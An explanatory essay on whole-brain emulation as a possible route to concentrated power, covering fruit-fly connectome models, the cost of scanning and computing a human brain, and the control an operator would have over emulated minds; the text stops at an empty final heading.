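# Control of brain scanning and computing as a route to concentrated power

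## What is brain emulation, and what must someone own to run it?

Brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. A project would scan the brain of a person (the template), rebuild it as a computer model and run the model. Each running copy is called an emulation, though some authors write "em" or "upload". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain or even a mouse brain, and the most advanced work concerns the fruit fly. Emulation has a political side because a mind that runs as software runs on somebody's computers. The operator, meaning whoever has working control of those computers, could copy that mind, restart it from a stored state, edit it or delete it. Whoever controls the scanners would choose whose mind becomes software.

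*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either recall the event or report no memory of it. The difference matters to anyone who wants a hundred copies of a trusted official, because an imitation trained on the official's letters may sound right but act quite differently in a crisis.

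### From a brain to a running program

Researchers first record the living brain's activity, using electrodes or microscope images of neurons that light up as they fire, and switch individual neurons on or off to see what follows. Technicians then fix the tissue chemically and cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, which destroys the brain, and photograph every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section. People correct its mistakes, such as fusing two neurons into one or cutting a branch short, in a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections (synapses) between them. Modellers add rules for how neurons behave and finally connect the model to a real or simulated body, so that it can receive sensory input and act on it.

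*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents a connectome, but not an emulation, of one adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 54.5 million synapses. Another team had already photographed the brain and put the images in the public domain. Fly laboratories proofread the neurons that interested them, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the remaining work with help from volunteers.

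### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome records which neurons touch and at how many points, but not how strong each contact is, how it changes with learning, or how the surrounding chemistry affects it. Someone must supply that information before a computer can use the map to simulate neural activity.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, supplied them in about the simplest way possible. They modelled 127,400 neurons, fewer than the finished map contains, probably because they used an earlier release. (*Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives one such release 127,978 neurons, with the visual regions about 80% complete.) Every model neuron works like a leaky bucket. Input raises its voltage, the voltage drains back towards rest, and if it reaches a threshold the neuron fires and resets.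 For neuron i:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

Here v_i is the voltage of neuron i, V_rest is −52 millivolts, and T, the time over which the voltage drains, is 20 milliseconds. Recent input, g_i, fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When neuron j fires, g_i rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from j to i if j excites its targets, and falls by the same amount if j inhibits them. Neuron i fires when v_i reaches −45 millivolts.

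Very little of this was measured in the fly whose brain was imaged. Software counted that fly's synapses, and an algorithm inferred from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The voltages and time constants come from earlier fly research and are the same for every neuron, whatever its shape or type. The 0.275 millivolts is a free parameter. Shiu and colleagues also assumed that no neuron fires until something drives it.

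The model still did well on the two circuits the researchers tested, feeding and antennal grooming. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis. When they randomly shuffled the connection weights, activity reached MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs. The model also predicted that one class of taste neurons suppresses feeding, although biologists had thought those neurons signalled attractive tastes, and experiments on live flies confirmed the prediction. Of 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with experimental results.

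That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy. Many of the predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types, which tested whether activating each type would make the fly extend its proboscis. For 92 of them it did not, so a model that always predicted no extension would have scored 87% on the screen. Shiu and colleagues put the accuracy at 84% without the screen, which is the better figure to use, though it covers two circuits rather than the fly's behaviour as a whole.

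The model's failed predictions show what a wiring map lacks. One cell type, Phantom, triggers feeding in live flies but did nothing in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which has no effect in the model because its neurons are inactive until stimulated. A second type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that the model leaves out.

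Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, found more gaps when they ran a newer map with the same settings. This map has 172,433 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In the escape circuit, the signal to jump never reached the jump muscle's motor neuron, because the map shows only chemical synapses and an electrical junction carries much of that signal in a living fly. The team had to add the link by hand. In the smell circuit, any odour activated 68% of the cells that encode smells for learning, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the team cut one class of synapse to 15% of the strength estimated from synapse counts.

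Repairs like these are possible because fly biologists already know roughly what the correct result looks like, but nobody has a comparable reference for one person's memories and character.

### The fly with a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom and then eats. Its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result "a copy of a biological brain", as Futurism reported. The claims in the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), are much more modest.

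Eon joined existing parts into a loop. Events in the virtual world switch on sensory neurons in the Shiu model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. Eon's software reads a few output neurons, such as one type for forward speed, two for steering and one for feeding. Ready-made walking controllers turn those readings into leg movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the loop starts again. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each neuron's firing affects movements such as turning. They also described the visual activity in their system as somewhat "decorative", since it hardly influenced what the fly did.

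So the brain model chooses among a few behaviors, and the simulated body carries them out. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the command "go forward" into coordinated movements of six legs, and Eon's fly has none of these neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a long critique from the same month, argues that a script with three rules (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that reaching the food proves little and that an emulation should be judged by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as the living animal's.

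Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested the complaint in an experiment, reported in *The digital sphinx*. They attached the connectome of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly body, and trained a separate network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked convincingly. Eon set its translation by hand instead of training a network, but in both cases the coordination of the legs came from outside the connectome. Philip Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly is "not a full blown copy". By mid-October Eon had still published no peer-reviewed paper on the integration, according to *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant.

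Minnick and colleagues reported a stronger result that month. Their simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses, but only 18% when they shuffled which neurons connected to which, while keeping each neuron's number of connections. The drop looks like good evidence that the measured wiring does the navigating, but in November Muñoz Arias rebuilt the loop and traced the navigation to a hand-written steering rule that takes a single number from the network (*The cyborg fly*, 2026). If that is right, the fly gets lost after the shuffle because that number is wrong, and even the original network never computed a route. Both papers are preprints, and the dispute is open.

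Muñoz Arias also ran complete nervous systems from a female and a male fly in simulated bodies. The flies extended the proboscis in response to sugar, and their legs pushed back when pushed. Neither fly could hold itself up or walk on six legs, and both tipped over. As of late 2026, a fly's wiring produces reflexes and some rhythms and commands, but engineers still have to supply the coordination.

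### Where the field stands

Zanichelli and colleagues find that recording, mapping and modelling have all improved greatly since 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the first detailed roadmap for whole-brain emulation. But no one has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. The closest attempt covers about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, too slowly to catch individual firings. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The largest human sample at that resolution is about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also scored existing models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them.

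Simulating more neurons does not get around this. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by the survey's project lead, describes a Fudan University group that simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The group had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells.

The field is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 counting neighbouring work in neuroscience, hardware and software. Researchers and companies in the field also overlap. They disclose that Shiu, one of the survey's five authors, holds equity in Eon. The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle where another of the five works, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a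 human one a few decades from now, though these are guesses by people who want the project to succeed.

According to the survey, mapping can in principle grow to a human brain because laboratories can slice and photograph dead tissue for as long as they like, but recording from a living brain runs into physical limits much sooner. A human project would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from how they look and connect, using rules learned in flies and fish, where researchers can measure both. Nobody has those rules yet. Whoever works them out first and keeps them private would own the part of the process that rivals could not quickly reproduce with money alone.

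### What a project would have to control

An emulation project needs facilities that can preserve, slice and image a whole human brain, and software to interpret the images and run the result. Much of the fly software is public, which let Eon, a small startup, build its demonstration from other people's work. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared in March, Eon had published the code for its brain model but not for the link to the body. How the images are interpreted also affects how an emulation behaves. One of the two emulated flies that Muñoz Arias ran would follow a moving pattern only to the right, because the map's makers had left most of its left visual system unlabelled. Whoever labelled the map of a person's brain would likewise be deciding, perhaps without noticing, what the emulation was like.

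The project also needs computers and the electricity to run them. According to the Allen Institute, a human brain would require something like an entire data centre. The project could rent this equipment, but the owner's engineers may then have as much practical control over the emulations as the project does. For this reason, "operator" refers to whoever has control, regardless of legal title.

Last, someone has to agree to be scanned. With present methods, that person must be dead or willing to die for the scan, perhaps after long recording sessions. A project that wants copies of a particular general or chip designer cannot scan someone else instead.

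### Concentrated power and capture

Power is concentrated when one person or a small group can decide things for everyone else, and the others have no practical way to refuse, outvote or remove them. Owning the equipment does not by itself concentrate power, since a public hospital could own every brain scanner in the world under rules that kept its directors from ruling anybody. Such an arrangement would go wrong through capture, in which a person or faction gains control of the infrastructure and uses it against the purposes for which others entrusted it.

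The worry is that brain emulation could make rulers less dependent on other people. Rulers need soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom can refuse orders, resign or talk to the press. If emulation works and one organisation controls the scanners, software and computers, it could scan a few able, loyal people and staff whole departments with their copies, so that it needed far fewer outsiders. If a copy objected, the operator could restore it to an earlier saved state or delete it, which nobody can do to a human employee. This advantage might let the group overtake every rival and stay ahead permanently, and anyone who captured the organisation would gain that power. All of this is conjecture. The copies might refuse anyway, competitors might catch up or steal the software, advanced AI might arrive first and make copied people unnecessary, or the owners might divide control early enough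 that no single person could use it this way.

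## How do scanning and computing limit which minds run, and how many?

Scanning determines whose minds exist as software, while computing capacity limits how many copies can run at once and how fast. An emulation project with one scan and an enormous data centre could run a large workforce, but every worker would be a copy of the same person. A project with a thousand scans and only a few machines would have to leave nearly all of the scans in storage. If scans are scarce, power goes to whoever chooses which people are scanned, whereas a shortage of machines gives power to whoever decides which copies run.

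### One expensive scan, many cheap copies

The images of a human brain would need far more storage than the finished map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The world's available digital storage totaled about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Compression might shrink the images 128-fold, which would still leave around 20 million terabytes.

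A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses. A map that used 12 bytes for each, enough to identify the receiving neuron and record the type and strength of the contact, would take up about 2 petabytes, or 2,000 terabytes. Seventy large hard drives would hold it. Cloud storage at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $40,000 a month, and a 100-gigabit line could send a copy to another city in two days. An emulation that learns would need more space to track how each synapse is changing, but probably only a few times more.

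So almost all of the cost is in the first copy, as with a film. But the images keep some value after that copy is made. Zanichelli and colleagues expect early projects to keep detailed image data, because nobody yet knows which features of the tissue matter. A project with the images could go back for a detail the first version left out, which someone who obtained only the 2 petabytes could not do.

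### The price of the first scan

The first worm connectome, which researchers traced by hand and published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. The total cost still rose, from around $5 million to around $10 million, because the fish has about 100,000 neurons and the worm has about 300.

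Estimates of the money and time needed to map a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, have fallen sharply since 2023. That year the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the cost of imaging at $200–300 million and human proofreading at another $7–21 billion, with the whole job taking up to 17 years. Asimov Press compares this with a much newer estimate of $100 million and about five years, or less than $1.50 per neuron. Three advances are supposed to explain the drop. A swellable polymer enlarges the tissue about twentyfold, so light microscopes can do work that used to need electron microscopes. Protein barcodes give each neuron its own colour, making it easier to trace. AI now does much of the proofreading, which made up over 95% of the Wellcome figure.

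The $100 million figure is a bold projection. E11 Bio, the nonprofit that developed the barcodes, demonstrated them on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse tissue, one fifty-thousandth of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues, who produced the new estimate, hedge it themselves. In a short summary of their survey, they list a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more, but their cost chart gives it a budget of $1 billion.

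Mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion, which no project could pay. At $1 each it would cost $86 billion, which a large government could pay if it cared enough. The summary's chart shows the price falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030 and marks $100 billion as the budget for a human connectome.

Both prices probably understate the cost of scanning a human brain. A larval zebrafish has 100,000 neurons in about a tenth of a cubic millimetre. A human brain has some 14 times as much tissue per neuron, and the scan has to cover all of it. The number of microscopes needed may therefore be a better guide to the cost than the number of neurons.

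The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, capture up to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. A human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres contains about 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. Scanning it would take one machine roughly 190,000 years, or 38,000 machines five years. Zanichelli and colleagues price an advanced instrument of this general kind at $0.5–10 million, so 38,000 machines would cost between $19 billion and $380 billion, and maintaining them would cost about as much again.

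Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue, could bring this down a great deal. In the best demonstration so far, a team used an ordinary laboratory microscope to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre at the necessary resolution in six and a half hours. At that rate a human brain would take 890,000 machine-years, which is worse than electron microscopy. Another light microscope, which costs $175,000–250,000, captures voxels about 56 times faster but is too coarse to trace every neuron. Nobody has built a machine that combines its speed with the finer resolution, but if someone could, 16,000 of them at the same price could scan a human brain in a year, at an equipment cost of $3–4 billion.

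The microscopes used for the first brain could be reused, so a second scan would need labour, chemicals and repairs, but no new fleet. A project that could scan one person a year could scan ten in a decade. Scanning would mainly limit how quickly people could be scanned, and the owner of the microscopes would decide who came next. Templates might also have to be chosen well before they died, because barcoding works by sending genes into living neurons, usually inside a virus. The best virus that researchers can inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells.

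### How many copies would fit in a data centre?

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives the standard estimates of the computing needed to emulate a human brain at normal speed, which range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. The figure depends almost entirely on how much biological detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows. A network of simple spiking neurons, like those in the fly model, would need about 10^18. A model that divides each neuron into many compartments, each with its own electrical behaviour, would need about 10^22.

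Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, ranked a site called Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. If its chips perform 10^12 operations per second for every watt the site draws, the whole site performs about 9.5 × 10^20 operations per second. That efficiency is about the best that recent AI chips achieve on low-precision arithmetic when the power used for cooling and networking is included.

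| Operations per second per emulation | Emulations at human speed | Power for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | about 950 | 1 megawatt |
| 10^22 | about 0.09 | 10 gigawatts |

At the lower computing requirement, the largest AI data centre in the world could run 950 emulations at human speed, enough to staff a government department. It could instead run 95 at ten times human speed, provided the chips could exchange signals quickly enough. At the higher requirement, it could run a single person at less than a tenth of normal speed, and running that person in real time would take nearly eleven such sites.

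The figure of 950 is generous, because AI chips are fastest when they multiply large blocks of numbers, while simulating a brain means making small updates all over memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about a fifteenth as many operations per second on its general-purpose circuits as it does at its fastest, which would reduce the number of emulations to 64.

Memory could be an even tighter limit. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, El Capitan, an American supercomputer of a class that typically costs $600 million, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. It could hold only two minds of 2 petabytes each. Computing speed has also grown far faster than memory. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as a leading supercomputer of 2004 but has only 540 times the memory.

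Better programming would make simulations faster. Most simulations update every synapse thousands of times a second, even when no signal arrives. A program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives could cut the number of operations perhaps a hundredfold, though it would still have to keep every synapse in memory.

The largest brain simulation so far, a human-scale one by a Fudan University group, needed 14,000 chips and took two minutes to compute each second of brain activity, Asimov Press reports. It averaged 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times too few.

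Zanichelli and colleagues think a somewhat more detailed human model would fit on a cluster of about 100,000 chips. Their estimate leaves out the long-term changes in synapses that store memories, so an emulation built to that specification could not form new memories. It would be of limited use as an official, however many copies the operator could afford, because it would forget each briefing as soon as the briefing ended.

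### Which limit would bind last?

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to work out whether computers, scanning or neuroscience would hold up emulation longest. A Monte Carlo model draws uncertain inputs at random, many times over, and counts how often each result comes up. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Each one drew:

- a level of biological detail, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons;
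- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion;
- a future path for the price of computing, which he fitted to historical data and which flattens out in the end;
- a date within the next 30 years when serious work on scanning begins;
- the time needed to make scanning work, about 10 years, give or take 10;
- the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, with a much wider spread of 30 years.

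Emulation then arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

T_emulation = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

In Sandberg's model, hardware was the last requirement to be ready in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%, and the median arrival date was 2064. The split depends heavily on the data and assumptions used for the price of computing, so the model cannot establish which of the three is the bottleneck. When Sandberg used an older data set, neuroscience came last in 51% of scenarios, hardware in 32% and scanning in 17%. When he assumed steady exponential growth, which gave slower progress in the early decades, hardware was generally last and the median arrival date moved to 2115.

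It is more useful for showing how the outcome depends on which technology arrives last. Sandberg measured overshoot, the number of emulations that $1 million of computing could run on the day emulation first works. If hardware arrives last, overshoot is small because the project can only just afford one emulation with its budget of $1 million to $1 billion, so $1 million buys between a thousandth of an emulation and one. If scanning or neuroscience arrives last, computers will have been getting cheaper during the wait, and the first successful emulation could be copied a vast number of times almost at once.

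The most tightly clustered half of Sandberg's scenarios had overshoots below 1,000, but a quarter reached several billion and a tenth reached 10^16. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these extremes, which require the brain to be unexpectedly simple and computers to keep improving for decades. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second now costs roughly $30,000. If an emulation needed 10^18 operations per second, $1 million would buy about a thirtieth of the hardware to run one, so an emulation that worked tomorrow would not produce a population explosion.

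The order in which the technologies arrive also affects how much warning everyone else gets. If computers are the last obstacle, people will probably see emulated mice long before anyone can afford an emulated human. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough could come after decades of apparent failure, when few people are still paying attention. Sandberg adds that if scanning comes last, a few brains might serve as templates for many emulations.

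The 8% probably understates how likely this last case is. Sandberg gave his projects a budget for computing but none for scanning, so the model covers when scanning first works but not how many people anyone could afford to scan. If hardware arrives last, there might still be only three templates, because each one cost $86 billion. The remaining inputs are Sandberg's own guesses, as he says.

Zanichelli and colleagues, writing after 2014, conclude that experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, is now the main barrier to better brain models. If that remains true up to human emulation, spare computing capacity will build up while neuroscientists gather the data, and the first project to succeed could expand quickly. But their conclusion rests mostly on small animals, whose brain models already fit on a single chip. If emulating a human brain takes 10^22 operations per second, it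 would still have to wait for more computing power.

### How few templates would be enough?

Hanson (1994) suggests in *If Uploads Come First* that a very small number of scans could supply a large part of an economy's labor. In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. She agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. The copy could also borrow the price of its own hardware and repay it from wages. Even a few emulations willing to be copied on these terms would keep making copies until pay in the profession fell to the lowest wage any of them would accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of the one willing to work for least.

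Even if few people volunteer or each scan is very expensive, Hanson argues, emulations still displace other workers, only more slowly, because copies can train for trades that no scanned person ever practised. Training then works like writing software, with a large cost paid once and spread over every copy sold. In the extreme case, copies of a few dozen people could fill most jobs. The argument also implies that expensive scanning makes concentration worse. If anybody could be scanned for the price of a car, thousands of lawyers would compete to be the one who was copied. If only a few dozen people have been scanned, their copies face no competition from emulations of anyone else, and whoever selected those people has also decided whose copies make up most of the workforce.

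Hanson names several obstacles: early emulations would lack ordinary bodies, most jobs take time to learn because people pick them up by working alongside others, and a profession full of copies of one person might be short of new ideas. He also assumes that human-level AI remains out of reach, and that assumption matters a great deal now.

Computing is currently the tightest limit on how many minds could run. Replacing the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers with emulations that each use one megawatt would take around a thousand times the world's electricity supply. Hanson assumed a brain could run on 10^15 instructions per second, at the bottom of the roadmap's range. On the same chips, each emulation would then use one kilowatt, and replacing all workers would take about as much electricity as the world now produces. So copies of a few dozen templates could fill most jobs only if brains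 turn out to need little computing or computers become far more efficient.

A group seeking power, however, would not need to fill most jobs. Nine hundred and fifty copies would barely affect a labour market, but they could fill many senior posts in ministries, banks and intelligence agencies. For that purpose, scanning the right few people matters more than having a lot of computing power.

### What would a rival find hardest to duplicate?

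A buyer who reserved several years of a microscope manufacturer's output could delay everyone else's brain scanning. Only a handful of institutions own several fast electron microscopes, and few companies can make the multi-beam kind. One project led by the Allen Institute plans to spend five years imaging 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with two 91-beam machines. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 of these machines.

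Expansion microscopy weakens a microscope manufacturer's control over scanning, because the chemistry is public and a standard microscope can do the imaging. A human scan would still be expensive and require thousands of machines, but they would be fairly simple, so a second manufacturer could copy them more easily than multi-beam electron microscopes. X-ray imaging is less mature and generally needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Researchers already compete for time on synchrotrons, so whoever allocates that time could shut a project out.

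Tracing software is harder to judge. Google Research built PATHFINDER, the program behind much of the new optimism about mouse brains, and has published its method, so a competent rival could write something similar. But proofreaders' corrections become training data for the next version, so a project that had mapped ten brains would trace the next one more accurately than a newcomer could. A rival can also read how barcoding works, but delivering the genes to nearly every neuron in a living human brain would take years of biological and medical work that nobody has done.

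Chips and power are the inputs that governments find easiest to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons, all developed for AI. Large computing sites are detectable because they need a lot of chips, electricity and cooling. Users can be excluded because a physical chip can only be in one place, whereas anyone with a copy of a program can use it. Regulators can quantify computing power by counting chips and adding up their capacity. Production is also concentrated, since a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips, and a single company makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

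How far this carries over to emulation depends, like the population figures, on how much computing one emulation needs, which is unknown. At 10^22 operations per second, one emulation would need 10 gigawatts, and nobody could hide it. At 10^18, it would need about a thousand AI chips and a megawatt, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building. In that case, a government that monitored only the largest sites would detect someone running a very large number of copies but could easily miss someone running five.

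Control over computing also gives more power to governments and chip companies than to any emulation project. Several large firms own data centres, and a rival project could rent space from one of them. To deny a rival computing power, the leading project would need the cooperation of those firms or of a government with authority over them.

The rules for turning a scan into a working mind look harder to duplicate than any of these inputs. Learning those rules takes recordings of living brains matched with maps of the same brains, and Zanichelli and colleagues call such data exceptionally rare. But the finished rules would probably be small enough to copy, so a private lead would last only as long as they stayed secret.

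Most current efforts to widen access deal with equipment and methods. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, is developing barcodes, and the newer light microscopes cost a small fraction of what a fast electron microscope does. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme that pays for 11 projects to develop tools for mapping whole brains. One of them, a $33 million project led by Harvard, seems to have lost funding after the agency changed its priorities in early 2025, though the technical work appears to be continuing.

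Progress on sharing data is slower. Experts who spoke to Zanichelli and colleagues guessed that less than 5% of existing recordings of brain activity are public in any form. In their summary, Zanichelli and colleagues list remedies that funders could pay for, including a shared store of data and computing, and a central "BrainFab" that would scan brains on an industrial scale at a cost of $1 billion or more. This facility would spare smaller groups from buying their own microscopes, but those groups would then have to queue at one place for scans.

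## What could an operator do to an emulated mind?

The operator of an emulated mind can copy, pause, save, revert, speed up, isolate, observe, edit or delete it. Anyone running a program can do most of these things to it, but editing a mind precisely requires an understanding of the brain that a first emulation project may well lack. An operator who could rewrite loyalties could scan almost anybody instead of having to find people who are already loyal.

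A project could run a mind without understanding it. Hanson compares emulation to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, as long as they know its language. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of neurons and synapses. Someone could know that language well and still have no idea where the brain stores a person's political opinions.

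### Powers that need no neuroscience

At any moment, an emulation consists of a map of neurons and a long list of numbers that change as it runs, such as voltages and synapse strengths. To save it, the operator briefly stops the program and writes all of this to storage. Loading that record onto a second set of machines makes a copy, which starts out identical to the original and diverges as their experiences differ. Pausing is simpler, because the program only has to stop calculating the next step. The emulation would not notice the pause, though it might later see that the clock had jumped.

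Reversion replaces an emulated mind's current state with an earlier saved one. It is a crude way to make someone forget, since an operator who wants an official to forget a conversation she had on Tuesday must erase everything she has learned since. It also doesn't undo actions she has already taken, such as sending an email.

If an operator deletes a running copy but keeps a recent saved state, the mind loses only the time since the save. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg speaks of "partial deaths", which may not seem as bad as ordinary death. If the operator also erases the saved states, the mind is gone for good unless someone else has a copy.

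Changing an emulation's speed takes computing power but no neuroscience, and slowing it down takes little computing power. At a thousandth of normal speed, an emulation would experience about nine hours per calendar year, so an operator could get an awkward person out of the way for decades without deleting them.

Isolating an emulated mind requires some knowledge of the senses, but a working emulation would already have that built in. Everything it sees and hears arrives as data through a channel that the operator controls, so the operator could cut it off from other people with one command. Cutting off all input would probably ruin it. Hanson expects an upload with no connection to the world to go mad or attempt suicide. Building a false world that could fool an intelligent adult for weeks would take a lot of work, but most of it would be programming.

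### Watching and editing

An operator could record every simulated neuron, which no experimenter can do in a living human brain. Finding a thought in that recording would take neuroscience that nobody has, but the operator could get much of the same information more easily by questioning copies. To learn whether an official plans to resign, for example, it could copy her, question the copy for as long as it liked and then delete it, all without her knowledge. The operator could also put thousands of copies into situations where it knew whether they were lying and train software to spot the difference, though nobody knows how well that would work.

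Edits to an emulated mind range from very easy to impossible with present knowledge. Anyone with access can change a number, as researchers did when they cut one class of synapse in their simulated fly to 15% of its estimated strength. Such an edit is about as blunt as a drug, which also acts on many synapses at once. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects that operators could imitate drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes this way. He thinks most such changes would leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. Blunt edits could also be used kindly. For example, Sandberg proposed giving virtual painkillers to virtual mice, according to Gizmodo.

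Changing one loyalty and nothing else is much harder. Nobody knows which synapses store a general's loyalty to the constitution, and the same synapses probably serve other memories and habits. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) compares the problem to modifying language models, which engineers find hard to change in one narrow domain without affecting others.

An operator who doesn't understand how an emulation works might try to change it by trial and error. Shulman describes giving thousands or millions of copies different kinds of training, testing them, producing the next generation from the best performers and deleting the others. He suggests testing changes to the software in the same way. Whether this is feasible depends on how much computing an emulation needs. If each emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, the largest AI data centre could run about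 8 million one-hour trials a year, doing nothing else. At 10^22 it could run about 800, too few to test more than a tiny fraction of the possible changes to a brain with 170 trillion synapses.

Many of these trials would produce damaged people. Sandberg, quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, argues that if we are not allowed to switch off a human patient, we are not allowed to switch off the equivalent emulation either. A careful project could therefore end up supporting many emulated "patients" with no realistic hope of a cure. An unscrupulous one would delete them and use the machines for the next trial, so it would probably learn to edit minds sooner.

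### One day's work from one saved state

People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. Shulman describes how an operator could use this by regularly saving an emulation and finding the state in which it worked best. For each short task, the operator would start a copy from that state and delete it when the task was done, freeing the machines for another fresh copy. For a longer task, one copy could first study the material. The operator would then save that copy and make new copies from it to do the separate parts.

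An operator can learn about the loyalty of a whole workforce by testing a few copies in staged situations, because all copies of a saved state begin with the same motives. Experience might still change a copy's values later, so Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and replacing it with a new copy of the state that passed the tests.

He thinks this would work best with emulations who accept deletion for the sake of the group, and he calls such a group a superorganism. An operator could delete emulations without their consent, but a copy who dreads being deleted at the end of the hour may spend that hour looking for a way to avoid it.

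Suppose an emulated official reviews permit applications, each of which takes a little under an hour. She sleeps well, reads a briefing, and at nine on Monday morning the operator saves her state. The operator has enough machines to run 100 emulations at once, and every hour it loads 100 copies of that state. Loading might take four minutes if each machine read its own part of the brain from a fast local drive. Each copy works on one application for 56 minutes and files a decision, and then the operator deletes it. By nine on Tuesday, 2,400 copies have handled 2,400 applications. The saved state contains no memory of this work, so any new copy would start out believing it was still Monday morning.

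Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em*, Hanson's later book about an economy of emulations, quotes figures that help estimate the gain. Mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1% per minute, and rest restores about 1% per minute.

| Worker | Hours of peak-quality work per day |
|---|---|
| Human, eight-hour day with breaks | about 7 |
| One emulation left running, working all 16 waking hours with breaks | about 14 |
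| Fresh copy every hour, around the clock | about 22 |

The 100 sets of machines would therefore do the work of about 310 human officials. Most of the gain comes from eliminating sleep and free time. Replacing the emulation every hour yields only about 50% more work than letting one emulation work all day. Shulman suggests that his method might multiply productivity severalfold, but that would require workers to be far more productive at their best than when ordinarily rested. This may be true of mathematicians, but it seems less likely for permit officers.

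At today's prices, this would also be a poor way to save money. Even at 10^18 operations per second, each emulation needs about $30 million of chips. Spread over five years and including electricity, that is roughly $750 an hour for each emulation, or $1.8 million in total for the whole day. No permit office would pay that much, but someone who needed 100 completely reliable people for the week of a coup might think it cheap.

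Another drawback of reusing a copy of an official saved on Monday is that she never learns of rule changes made on Tuesday. Alexander describes an arrangement that could help. One "trunk" copy goes on holiday every day. Each morning the operator makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them, so every worker remembers a life of constant holidays. The trunk could read the news while on holiday, so that each day's new copies would know about rule changes. But the trunk would then keep changing, and loyalty tests on last month's version may not apply to this month's.

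### How much could loyalty tests prove?

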